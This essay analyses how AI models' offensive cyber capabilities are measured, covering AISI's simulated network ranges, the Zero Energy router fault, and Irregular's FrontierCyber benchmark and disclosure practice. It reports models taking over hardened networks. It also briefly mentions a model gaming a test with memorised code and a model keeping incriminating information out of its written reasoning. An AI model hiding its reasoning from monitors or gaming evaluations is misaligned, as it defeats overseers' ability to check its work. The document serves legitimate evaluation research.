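AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, is a small and weakly defended company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The planted path runs from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI divides this path into 32 steps and marks nine larger milestones on its charts, but McFadyen and colleagues call each of the 32 steps a "milestone". If a human expert needs 20 hours for the whole path, the average step takes about 38 minutes.

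AISI described the range in detail in a March 2026 study of seven models, none of which completed it. The following month, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Completed attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, first count | Late April | 2 of 10 | Not reported |
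| GPT-5.5, later count | Mid-May | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Mid-May | 6 of 10 | Not reported |

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, for a total of 220, and its three complete attempts account for 96 of those steps. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three attempts in which it completed the chain. Evaluators should publish the result of every attempt on a range like this, because an average of 22 could also mean that all ten attempts stopped at step 22.

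AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could independently attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once somebody had gained access. Each of these qualifications comes from a condition in the scenario.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives AISI's first count for GPT-5.5, 2 successes in 10 attempts, and AISI's own post in mid-May gives 3 in 10. Chance alone could explain the difference, since two and three are the most likely results of ten attempts for a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. The model tested may also have changed in between, since the chart caption in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* calls it "GPT-5.5-Cyber", whereas AISI's text says GPT-5.5. The rise from 3 to 6 for Mythos Preview is larger, and AISI attributes it to the newer version of the model,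 which also did something on Cooling Tower that the older version couldn't.

AISI's estimate of the human time has also changed, from 14 hours in its March study to 20 in its April and July posts, which don't explain the difference. Neither figure is a measurement, so the 20-hour one is best read as AISI's current judgement. The choice has little effect on planning, because the gap is about half a doubling, or roughly two and a half months at AISI's February rate of progress. It matters more for claims that models can now do 20 hours of expert work.

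The 32 steps are most useful for testing weaker models. In July 2026 AISI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and found that it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. A test that reported only completions would have given both models zero. But AISI points out that the record of steps can't show why a model stalls. It may lack the skill for the next step, or it may be unable to keep a long attack going. Testers could find out by starting the model at step 12 with everything it should have gathered by then. If it succeeds from there, the length of the attack is the more likely problem.

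### Why seven steps proved harder than 32

Cooling Tower, AISI's other early range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery in a plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives its length as only seven steps. Even so, the version of Mythos Preview that first completed The Last Ones could not complete Cooling Tower. The newer version was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

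According to AISI's account of the first failure, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, so the attempts provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. That account doesn't support the explanation that models knew less about industrial equipment.

A better explanation is that a step has no fixed size. Designers decide where one step ends and the next begins, so the same work could make seven large steps or 30 small ones. The newer Mythos Preview's results give a rough idea of the difference. If every step in a range were equally hard and independent, completing 32 steps 60% of the time would require a success rate of about 98% per step, while completing seven steps 30% of the time would require about 84%. So the average step in Cooling Tower was considerably harder for the model than the average step in the 32-step range.

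The steps in a range are not equally hard, of course, and a single very difficult one can matter more than a long series of easy ones. Irregular's SOLVE+ scoring system tries to capture this. Before testing any model, the designers give each step a difficulty score from 0 to 10 based on the skill a person would need, and a colleague reviews the scores. They then combine the scores for the n steps:

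scenario score = planning score / 5 + ln(e^s1 + e^s2 + ... + e^sn − (n − 1))

Here s1 to sn are the scores of the steps, and the planning score, also from 0 to 10, covers coordinating the whole operation. Irregular left planning out of its earlier list of cyber skills, but here it can add as many as two points. Subtracting n − 1 ensures that steps with a score of zero add nothing.

Without the planning part, a hypothetical range of 32 steps that each score 3 would score 6.4, which Irregular would call medium. A range of seven steps, six that score 3 and one that scores 7, would score 7.1, which Irregular would call hard. These invented scores show how the shorter range can be harder. Irregular has not published scores for AISI's ranges.

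Length still affects the score. Those 32 equal steps together score more than twice as much as any one of them alone. In MITRE's APT29 scenario, the hardest step scores 3.4 and the whole scenario scores 5.4, but planning accounts for only 0.8 points of the difference. SOLVE+ is an early version, and it rates difficulty for people, which may not match difficulty for models.

The number of machines is no better a guide to difficulty than the number of steps. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* includes a company network of about 20 machines, roughly the size of AISI's The Last Ones. Agents using Opus 4.6 took over that network when nobody was defending it, but the same model completed only half of the chain in The Last Ones on average. The agents that took over the network worked as a team, which may explain part of the difference.

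The evidence that Cooling Tower is harder is fairly weak. Two equally difficult ranges would produce a gap as large as 6 out of 10 versus 3 out of 10 by chance about a quarter of the time. The better evidence is that no model completed Cooling Tower until the newer version of Mythos Preview did, and by then two models had already completed The Last Ones.

Cooling Tower also has a weakness as a test of industrial attacks, because an agent that can't get through the IT sections never reaches the industrial section that the range was built to test. The industrial testbed's scenario also passes through the office network before reaching the plant. That order is realistic, but designers could add a second starting position inside the plant network. Evaluators could then learn something about the industrial skill of models that fail the first half, and still run the whole attack.

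### For and against the planted path

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower both depend on a planted path, which makes up most of their value as measuring instruments. The designers can follow the path after every change to confirm that it still works, so they can rule out a broken range when a model scores zero. Every model faces the same steps, so AISI could see that GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11. Because the path is known, experts can also estimate how long it takes.

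However, a score on such a range measures only how often an agent succeeds when a way in exists, while a defender would also want to know how likely a real company is to have one. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its attempts on the Pellworth range, and half of all companies like Pellworth have a weakness that it could exploit in the same way. Its chance of success against a randomly chosen company of this kind is then 30%, assuming that real weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones. Designers can't use the range to learn what share of companies have such a weakness, because they planted the one it contains.

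The guarantee of a solution may also change how an agent behaves. An agent that recognises a test can reasonably assume one exists and keep searching, when a real attacker might have moved on to another company. Because the designers create much of the network to support the attack route, an unusual machine or file is also more likely to matter than it would be in a real office.

To reduce these problems while keeping the planted path, designers can add dead ends and several routes, as Irregular does in its campaign-level tests, and fill the network with machines unrelated to the attack. This makes the search more realistic, but a way in still exists.

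Until 2026, it was hard to test models usefully without guaranteeing a route through the network. Models that couldn't finish a known route through a weakly defended network would almost certainly have scored zero on a hardened network with no known route, so evaluators would have learnt little. That has changed for the strongest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found ways through a network in which the institute had deliberately planted none. A range of that kind is now the better test of what such models could do to a real company.

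Planted paths are still worth building to test models behind the frontier and to compare results over time. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and a known chain of steps would have shown how far it got.

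## Building a hardened network with no planted way in

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range whose designers had not planted a path to the objective. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it.

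Some press accounts describe the network wrongly. Mathur calls Zero Energy a simulation of an attack on a "small, weakly defended company network", but AISI uses those words for The Last Ones, a range it contrasts with Zero Energy. The mistake makes the result look like a repeat of one from April, when a model took over a weakly defended network.

### The network and its defences

Companies that use Windows usually manage their accounts, computers and permissions with Microsoft's Active Directory. A self-contained installation of it is called a forest. According to Help Net Security, Zero Energy has three forests, one each for the corporate side, management, and research and development. Each forest can have its own accounts and administrators, so an attacker who controls the corporate forest doesn't automatically control the research one. The IT staff presumably run the rest of the network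 from the management forest.

The range also has several other defences that security guidance commonly recommends.

| Control | What it does | What an attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forests | Divide accounts and administrators between parts of the company | One stolen account that works everywhere |
| Single sign-on | Lets staff log in once, through a central service | Many separate passwords, some of them weak |
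| Dedicated administration workstation | Keeps powerful accounts off everyday computers | Administrator logins left on ordinary machines |
| Signed or encrypted internal traffic | Lets computers detect altered messages, or hides their content | Easy eavesdropping and tampering |
| Endpoint protection | Blocks harmful software on each computer automatically | Common attack tools that the software recognises |

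None of these controls makes a network secure by itself, and some create new targets. Single sign-on, for instance, leaves fewer passwords to steal but makes the central login service more valuable to an attacker. Still, the combination is a real change from AISI's earlier ranges, which AISI said in April were easier targets than real networks, partly because they lacked security features.

SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build the range. It had also worked on the earlier ones. Its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, quotes AISI thanking the firm for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. A team with that experience knows which weaknesses to leave out of a hardened network, but the network may still contain others that the team doesn't know about.

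AISI also needed several copies of the network, because some of its test runs must have overlapped. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 runs from 10 to 13 November. Half the runs lasted about 15 hours or more and the shortest lasted over five, so together they must have taken at least 124 hours, and four days is only 96. Copying a range saves work, but it also copies any mistakes in the original.

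### What an expert review can establish

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on cyber security, helped review the security architecture. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, based on another outlet's summary, that the NCSC found no complete route to the objective.

A review like this can catch known mistakes, such as an administrator account with too many permissions or a server in the wrong part of the network. It can't prove that no route exists, because a route may depend on an undiscovered software flaw or on several settings that look harmless but are dangerous in combination. AISI therefore claims only that it didn't deliberately plant a route, which the designers can know.

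A review that finds no route is more reassuring when the reviewers are good at finding routes. Suppose the designers think there is a 50% chance that a route exists, and that the reviewers would find an existing route 60% of the time. If the review finds nothing, the chance that a route exists falls to about 29%. If the reviewers would find an existing route only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%.

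Designers rarely know that detection rate, but they could estimate it by giving the reviewers a copy of the network with a few weaknesses added and counting how many of those they find. The estimate would probably be too high, because weaknesses that a designer can think of are easier for other experts to spot. It would still be better than treating a clean review as proof that the network has no weaknesses.

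The reviewers may also be looking at something different from the network that the agents will attack. The NCSC helped to review Zero Energy's architecture, but the most serious fault was a router configuration error, which AISI's own review missed, according to Diario TI. The models succeeded against a network that differed from its design, so the NCSC may still have been right that the design had no complete route.

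It would also help to have human experts attack the finished range for a fixed period. Their failure wouldn't prove that the network was secure either, but they would be working on the actual machines, so they could find errors such as a wrongly configured router. If three experts each spent 40 hours without success, evaluators would have a rough idea of how hard the range is for people, which is difficult to estimate otherwise when nobody knows a solution.

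### Recognising success

AISI gave the agent a starting machine with standard security-testing tools and a network connection, but no login for the company's systems. The agent had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, the group of accounts and computers belonging to the company's research side. To prove it had done so, it had to submit the password hash of the domain's built-in administrator account. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that Windows stores instead of the password itself. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* describes this hash as a reusable credential.

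The designers can look up the correct hash because they control the network, so a program can check the answer even though nobody knows how an agent might get it. The hash works much like the flag in a CTF. Unlike a flag, which has no use outside the test, the hash would help an attacker who wanted to control the research domain.

A correct hash shows what the agent obtained but not how. The agent might have found a file left over from an earlier run, or used a fault in the range that no company would have. Evaluators can rule out the first possibility by setting a new password for each run. To check for the second, they have to read the record of the run, which takes more expertise than on a range with a planted path because they have no expected route to compare it with.

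The objective was also narrow. The agents got no hints about the route, but they knew from the start which domain and account to target. Zero Energy doesn't test whether they can find the valuable research and then copy it, as a real intruder would have to.

### What the designers give up

The 32 steps in AISI's The Last Ones describe one known route. Zero Energy has no such list, so partial progress is harder to measure. An agent that spends 40 hours learning how the login service works may be close to success or wasting its time, and evaluators can't tell which.

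They can still define some milestones from the network's layout, which they do know. A valid login anywhere, control of one company computer and administrative control of any forest would all be meaningful results, however the agent achieved them. An agent might skip some of these and go straight to the research domain, so reaching the objective should always count as full success. With these milestones, evaluators could tell whether a failed run had made any progress.

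The first successful runs also make earlier failures easier to interpret. Until the Astra models succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure could have meant that the network contained no route. Their success shows that the network AISI built did contain one, so the older model must have failed to find or follow it. Evaluators can also use the records of the successful runs to list the steps in an attack. But a list based on one model's route would be unfair to a model that takes another, so they would need to compare several runs first.

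Evaluators also lose the human completion time. Experts can't estimate how long a route takes if nobody knows one, so evaluators can't compare Zero Energy with time horizons or use the planning formula to estimate how long the range will last. 15 hours of GPT-6.2 Astra's running time doesn't correspond to any particular amount of human work, because a model can read a long manual in seconds and then spend hours on an idea that an expert would reject at once.

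### The results and the failed forecast

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs don't show that it will always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is harder to assess, because Help Net Security reports that it failed every time but not how many times it tried. Twelve failures would make a true success rate above 22% unlikely, but three would make only rates above about 63% unlikely. Even three failures would be enough to rank Sol below Astra, because if the two models were equally capable, the chance that all three failures in 15 runs would be Sol's is 1 in 455.

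GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's was 42.6 hours. The five hours reported in many headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. That run cost about 30% as much as the model's median run, which suggests that the model found a shorter way through and didn't simply work faster.

Tighter time or token limits would have hidden much of this capability. At least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes took 42.6 hours or more, so a one-day limit would have turned them into failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a budget of 70 million, which would be generous for a CTF, would have stopped at least half of its runs before they finished.

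AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learnt from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The models drew on knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges and took this as a sign that the models may be better at solving problems on their own.

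The range may also be part of the explanation. When a range has a planted path, an agent can succeed by recognising a weakness the designers already understood, with little need for original research. A model could therefore have had the ability earlier without showing it. The records of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs would help to settle this. If GPT-5.6 Sol also ran experiments but drew the wrong conclusions, the newer models are better at something it could already attempt. If it ran no experiments, the behaviour itself is probably new.

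The result came much sooner than AISI expected. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. According to cursdeguvernare.ro, AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber capability during the year, but progress still outpaced them.

GPT-6 Astra was released in September. If AISI finished the range shortly before the November tests, the five-month build began around June, and a model that could solve the range came out about halfway through. Without an estimate of how long the range would take a human, AISI must have relied mostly on judgement to forecast the risk of a model solving it so early.

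The router fault makes it harder to judge how wrong the forecast was. AISI presumably made its prediction about the range it meant to build, and the models solved an easier one. Nobody yet knows whether either Astra model can complete the intended version, and until that is tested, attributing the whole error to faster progress in AI would be premature.

### The router fault

The routing error let the agents skip the outward-facing machines and connect directly to protected internal services, including the servers that manage the company's accounts. The agents still had no logins. AISI describes this as an unintended "position of assumed compromise", meaning the test began as if the attacker had already got in.

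The runs therefore don't show whether the models could have made that entry themselves. They are better evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from inside, because the error gave them access to the servers but not the administrator's credential. The comparison between models is also still valid if GPT-5.6 Sol's runs had the same fault, since it would have had the same head start and still failed every time.

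The fault may even have made one part of the task harder. An attacker who takes over an outward-facing machine often finds something useful there, such as login details or a description of the network. An agent that skips the machine may never see these, so its position is not quite the same as if it had followed the intended route.

A rough calculation shows what is missing:

chance of success from outside = chance of getting in × chance of reaching the objective once in

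The 12 successes suggest that the second factor is high for GPT-6.2 Astra, at least from the accidental starting point, but they don't measure the first. If the model got in half the time, it would succeed in about half of its attempts on the intended range, and if it never got in, it would score zero.

### Compromises in simulating a modern network

AISI knowingly left another gap by turning off virtualisation-based security, a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard. These protections keep sensitive information, such as login secrets, in an isolated area that the rest of the operating system can't easily read. This makes it harder for an attacker who takes over a computer to steal the logins of other people who have used it.

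The reason was that the Windows protections didn't work well with nested virtualisation, which means running one layer of virtualisation inside another. A range normally consists of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one. The protections use virtualisation as well, so running them inside a range requires nesting.

This gap matters because the objective was itself a login credential, but its effect on the result depends on the routes the agents took. The gap made no difference to any successful run that never relied on secrets the missing protections would have guarded. If every successful run relied on such secrets, the result shows only that the models can take over a network without an important modern defence. AISI could check its records to see which of the 23 successful runs relied on them. It could also repeat a few runs with the affected computers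 on physical hardware and the protections turned on. Physical machines take longer to reset and copy, so this is more practical for a small check than for the main test.

The software was also somewhat out of date, with security updates from before September 2026, so by the November tests the range lacked at least ten weeks of fixes. A model might have used a flaw that a later update had removed, whether it knew of the flaw from training or discovered it independently. That route wouldn't work against a fully updated company. It could still be dangerous in practice because many companies are slow to install updates, but it would be weaker evidence that the model could break into a network that follows best practice.

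Updating the network's software between tests of different models would make the models' scores hard to compare, so designers can keep the original network and make a second copy with current updates. Evaluators can then retry the successful attack routes on the updated copy to see whether the updates closed them, and run the agents there from scratch to see whether they can find other routes.

Zero Energy also ran entirely on the company's own computers. AISI acknowledges that this is unusual today, since most organisations use cloud services to manage logins and security. AISI ran these tests without an internet connection, so the range couldn't include a live cloud service. AISI could install a local imitation, but an agent might attack flaws in it that the real service doesn't have. Evaluators can therefore learn little from this kind of test about companies whose logins depend on a cloud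 provider.

Other omissions could have made the attack harder or easier. The network is small, with no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in a company, so an attacker has fewer places to exploit but also less to search through. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The lack of a security team to notice the attack limits the comparison with a real company more than any of these details.

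The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". This makes sense in that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might improve the models' results. But the models might have done worse against the range that AISI intended, because the router fault let them skip the break-in and the missing protections may have made logins easier to steal.

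In a separate test in September, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but could not carry out successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because the targets were different and Zero Energy lacked some modern protections. But AISI's result doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra can defeat every target described as "hardened".

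### The revised range and the lessons for builders

The next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation and two starting positions. One will still be inside the network, but this time by design, so evaluators will know what access the agent has. AISI also intends to test models from other companies.

Evaluators can measure entry separately by starting some attempts outside the network and others inside it. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds in 12 of 12 attempts from inside but only 6 of 12 from outside. Then entry is the main obstacle, and the model probably manages it about half the time. With only the outside start, evaluators would have to work out from the records where each of the six failures happened. For a fair comparison, the inside start should give the agent everything it would have gained by breaking in, including any login details on the machine it would have taken over.

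The new version also needs a direct test of isolation. Zero Energy can be treated as five zones: the starting machine, the outward-facing machines and the three forests. That makes 20 one-way connections (5 × 4), and the design should specify what each one allows. A program can then try all 20 on every copy of the range and report any that work when the design forbids them. It has to try misleading traffic as well as ordinary requests, because the AISI fault involved connections that falsely appeared to come from inside the range, and ordinary requests alone might not have revealed it.

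A second safeguard is an alarm that goes off during a run if an agent reaches an internal server before it has taken over any outward-facing machine. When that happens, something is probably wrong with the range, and evaluators should pause to check. On Zero Energy, such an alarm could have exposed the fault during the first run in which an agent used it, before AISI had spent hundreds of hours of running time on the remaining runs.

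Builders should also keep a list of every difference between the design and the finished network, with the reason for it and its likely effect on the result. For Zero Energy, AISI could have listed the Windows protections and the date of the updates before testing any model, then added the router fault as soon as somebody noticed it. Listing known differences in advance makes it harder to play down an awkward one once the results are in, and the next team can see what to fix first.

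Once AISI fixes the router, it will no longer know for certain that the range can be solved, because the routes the Astra models found may all depend on the fault. If every model then fails from the outside start, AISI will again have to work out whether the models are too weak or the network has no way in.

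## Using real products as targets instead of simulated ones

Evaluators who test a model on a real product don't know whether the product has an exploitable flaw, but they can use many products so that the result depends less on any one of them. Irregular does this in FrontierCyber, a benchmark that gives models isolated copies of real phones, routers, databases, online services and networks to attack. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* reports that Irregular released the design in June 2026 after six months of work. GPT-6 Astra was later tested on 226 of the benchmark's challenges.

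### Turning a product into a test

Suppose Pellworth Freight keeps its customer records in a widely used database program. A simulation of Pellworth's network tests whether an agent can reach that database through the company's other machines. A FrontierCyber challenge would test whether the agent can break into the database program itself, without simulating Pellworth at all.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* divides each challenge into three parts. The environment is a particular version of the product with particular settings. The objective is a fixed security outcome, such as reading protected data, and the product reveals a hidden value when the agent achieves it. The configuration is the access, tools, information and budget the agent starts with. Every model gets the same three parts and no hint about the route to the objective. The settings have to be exact because one extra app or service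 can add or remove a route.

These fixed conditions separate the benchmark from ordinary bug-hunting, which companies already do with AI models. Bug-hunting can find real flaws in code that the product doesn't run in normal use or that an attacker can't reach. The number of flaws found also depends on the researchers' choice of product, their tools and luck.

Many challenges use current software, so the agent has to find a flaw that nobody has reported. Others use an old version with a published flaw, which the agent has to turn into a working attack. Irregular labels each challenge as one kind or the other because the two measure different skills. It keeps a product's normal defences enabled where the test setup supports them.

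### Predicting difficulty without knowing the answer

Before any model runs, Irregular predicts whether each challenge will be Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. It bases the prediction on the product and the starting position, including factors such as the programming language, how much code the agent can read, how closely researchers have examined the product and how often they have found flaws in it. It also guesses how many steps an attack would take. For a phone, Irregular first scores the nearest ordinary software, such as a browser if the attack begins with a web link, then multiplies that score to account for the type of access, the objective and the device.

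The firm's earlier scoring system, SOLVE, had stronger evidence behind it. A judge who knows the solution scores four things from 0 to 10: how hard the code is to read, how hard the flaw is to find, how hard the attack is to build, and how much specialist knowledge it takes. A formula combines the four scores, giving the most weight to the highest. Irregular checked SOLVE against 16 challenges from a 2023 contest with 2,073 registered teams. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge (on a logarithmic scale) and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it.

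That is a good fit, although 16 challenges is a small sample. But it doesn't carry over to FrontierCyber. Irregular says that SOLVE can't score a challenge that depends on a flaw unknown to the judge, because the judge has to know the flaw to rate how hard it is to find. Many FrontierCyber challenges depend on such flaws. Their difficulty bands are estimated from indirect signs, and the contest results are little evidence of how accurate those estimates are. The contest results also came from human teams, not models.

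### Markers for partial progress

Because no route is known, evaluators can't list the steps in advance, so Irregular places markers in the product. An agent should come across a marker only by getting past a defence. For example, a phone's web browser has no legitimate way to find out which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if an agent confined to the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the objective.

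A marker detects only the routes that pass it, so an agent may make real progress without triggering one. Markers that depend on the agent's written reasoning may become less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Evaluators would do better to search for the unique name in everything the tools return to the agent, as well as in the agent's reasoning.

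Benchmarks built on known flaws can measure partial progress more finely. ExploitBench, which the security company Bugcrowd launched with Carnegie Mellon University researchers in May 2026, covers 41 published flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser and checks 16 intermediate results for each flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* reports average scores of 9.90 out of 16 for Claude Mythos and 5.51 for GPT-5.5. ExploitBench can use one list of results because every target is the same kind of program, whereas FrontierCyber would need a separate list for each product.

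Irregular therefore combines three kinds of scoring. Automatic checks decide whether the agent reached the objective. Experts judge anything that needs interpretation, such as whether an unfinished attack contains a real flaw. A scoring model helps them read the records, and Irregular calibrates it against examples that experts have graded. A full success requires evidence from the product itself, so the scoring model can't turn a failure into one, and its errors should mainly affect the credit for partial progress.

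### Snapshots and memory

Real products, and what is publicly known about them, change over time. An update may block the only way into a phone, or researchers may publish a flaw that an agent previously had to discover. Irregular handles this with snapshots, which are dated versions of the benchmark that hold the challenges, software versions, settings, checks and scoring rules constant. It says that scores are comparable only if the runs used the same snapshot at the same time. Scores from June and September runs on the same snapshot aren't comparable, because some of the flaws may have become public in between.

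This rule is stricter than necessary for older models. OpenAI says that Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, so a model trained before June can't learn about a flaw published in July, even if the test takes place later. A newer model, however, may have read about that flaw in training. Evaluators could also report the comparison without the challenges whose flaws became public before the newer model's training cutoff.

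Models may also remember the product's code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test by Irregular in which GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that evaluators had planted in open-source programs. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Remembered code can help a model find a planted flaw because the model can compare the altered program with the original. It is less helpful for finding flaws that were already in the product, since the remembered copy probably contains them too.

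Models can still solve challenges based on published flaws by recalling what they know about those products. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw that OpenAI had described to it, then recalled a different published flaw in the same engine and exploited that one.

### What the two OpenAI models solved

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
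|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The increase is far too large to be chance. Irregular doesn't give the dates of the runs, so readers can't tell whether it followed its own rule about testing models at the same time, but a few newly published flaws would hardly account for 52 more solved challenges. Across all of Irregular's tests, the estimated cost per success was also about a third as high for Astra as for Sol, assuming the same price per token.

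Some challenges use published flaws, so the 86 successes do not represent 86 new ones. Irregular says only that Astra found "multiple" previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, and describes three in general terms. One, still present in the latest release of a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another, on an up-to-date phone, let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them.

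The third was in a common browser, and it shows that a real product can still be an unrealistic target. The test ran with the browser's sandbox switched off. The sandbox keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, and a real attacker would need a second flaw to get past it.

OpenAI made a similar mistake in its own test of a browser. Astra broke in after 29 hours, but experts then found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from limited access.

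In OpenAI's tests, Astra had the products' source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Irregular tested it under different conditions, and more limited resources may partly explain why Irregular found that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, despite these successes. OpenAI concluded that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, so an evaluator who had seen only the FrontierCyber results might have rated the model one level too low.

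### What the difficulty labels are worth

Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, which suggests that the labels don't measure how difficult the challenges are for Sol.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. Irregular doesn't give the sizes of the three lower bands, but if the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals imply roughly 40 Easy, 100 Medium and 80 Hard challenges. If a model's true success rate on Easy challenges were 30%, twice Sol's rate on Medium ones, it would do as badly as Sol did on 40 Easy challenges only about 2% of the time.

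Astra found a way into 63% of the Easy products, so the explanation also can't be that most of them had none. The mix of challenges could be responsible. If the Hard band contains more published flaws, its challenges may be easier than the label suggests. Results split by type of flaw would settle this. Irregular's signs of difficulty, such as years of scrutiny by human researchers, may also predict difficulty less well for models than for people.

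Astra's results fit the labels better. Its success rate on Easy challenges was about double its rate on Medium ones, so the Easy label does seem to reflect difficulty for a strong model. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. There is also some support for the Elite label, because Astra would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all seven Elite challenges if they were no harder than the Hard ones. Sol would have had a 27% chance, so its failure on all seven is very little evidence that they are harder.

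Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest difficulty level it can reach. By that definition Sol and Astra are equal, since both solved some Hard challenges and no Elite ones. But Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges overall, and for now that total is the better summary of capability. Irregular plans to correct its predicted difficulty levels using results, but it should then test the corrected levels on models it did not use for the correction. Otherwise scores will fall from Easy to Elite because Irregular sorted the challenges that way.

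### Planning disclosure before the run

An agent that takes over a simulated company harms nobody and reveals nothing an attacker could use directly, but one that breaks into the current version of a real database produces working instructions for attacking everyone who runs it. The evaluators are then responsible for telling the database's maker and keeping the flaw secret until a fix is available.

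Before the run, testers need to name the person who will confirm that a flaw is real, find out how the product's maker accepts reports, set a publication date and restrict access to the records. They also need to agree whether the AI developer that commissioned the test sees the details before the maker does. These decisions come first because after the run the testers will hold a dangerous file and have little time. Irregular is handling disclosure of the flaws found in its tests of Astra, and both it and OpenAI have withheld the product names. After its own tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and proposed fixes, then passed the findings to the software's maintainers.

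Someone also has to investigate failed runs in which the agent triggers a marker and then gets stuck, because the product may still have an unknown flaw. A team that budgets only for reporting full successes will probably leave some flaws unreported.

Disclosure also means that the challenge stops measuring discovery once the maker fixes the flaw and publishes it. This gives evaluators an incentive to delay disclosing flaws, particularly when only one model has solved a useful challenge, so they should commit to a deadline before they know which challenges will be affected.

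### Real products compared with simulated networks

| | Real products | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real code and defences, but often one product without a company around it | A whole company in outline, with invented systems and no real users |
| Repeatability | Good within a dated snapshot, poor over several months | Good for as long as the designers keep the network unchanged |
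| Known difficulty | Predicted; there may be no solution | Can be estimated if designers plant a path, otherwise just as uncertain |
| Useful life | Short for each flaw, possibly long for the whole collection | Ends when models solve the network, unless designers extend it |

Real products are a better test of whether a model can find new flaws in software that people depend on, while simulated networks better test whether it can move through an organisation, decide what is worth taking and combine small discoveries. FrontierCyber includes some networks, but Irregular lists richer ones as future work and relies on CyScenarioBench for most of its testing of these skills. Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, up from 27% for Sol.

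Tests that use real products can still become too easy quickly. In results Bugcrowd presented in June, Mythos fully exploited 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. By September, OpenAI reported a score of 100% for Astra, counting the best of five attempts at each flaw. OpenAI suspects that memorised flaws inflated that score, but the test is now too easy either way. FrontierCyber should stay useful for longer because Irregular can add new products and versions. Astra left 140 of its challenges unsolved, though nobody knows how many can be solved.

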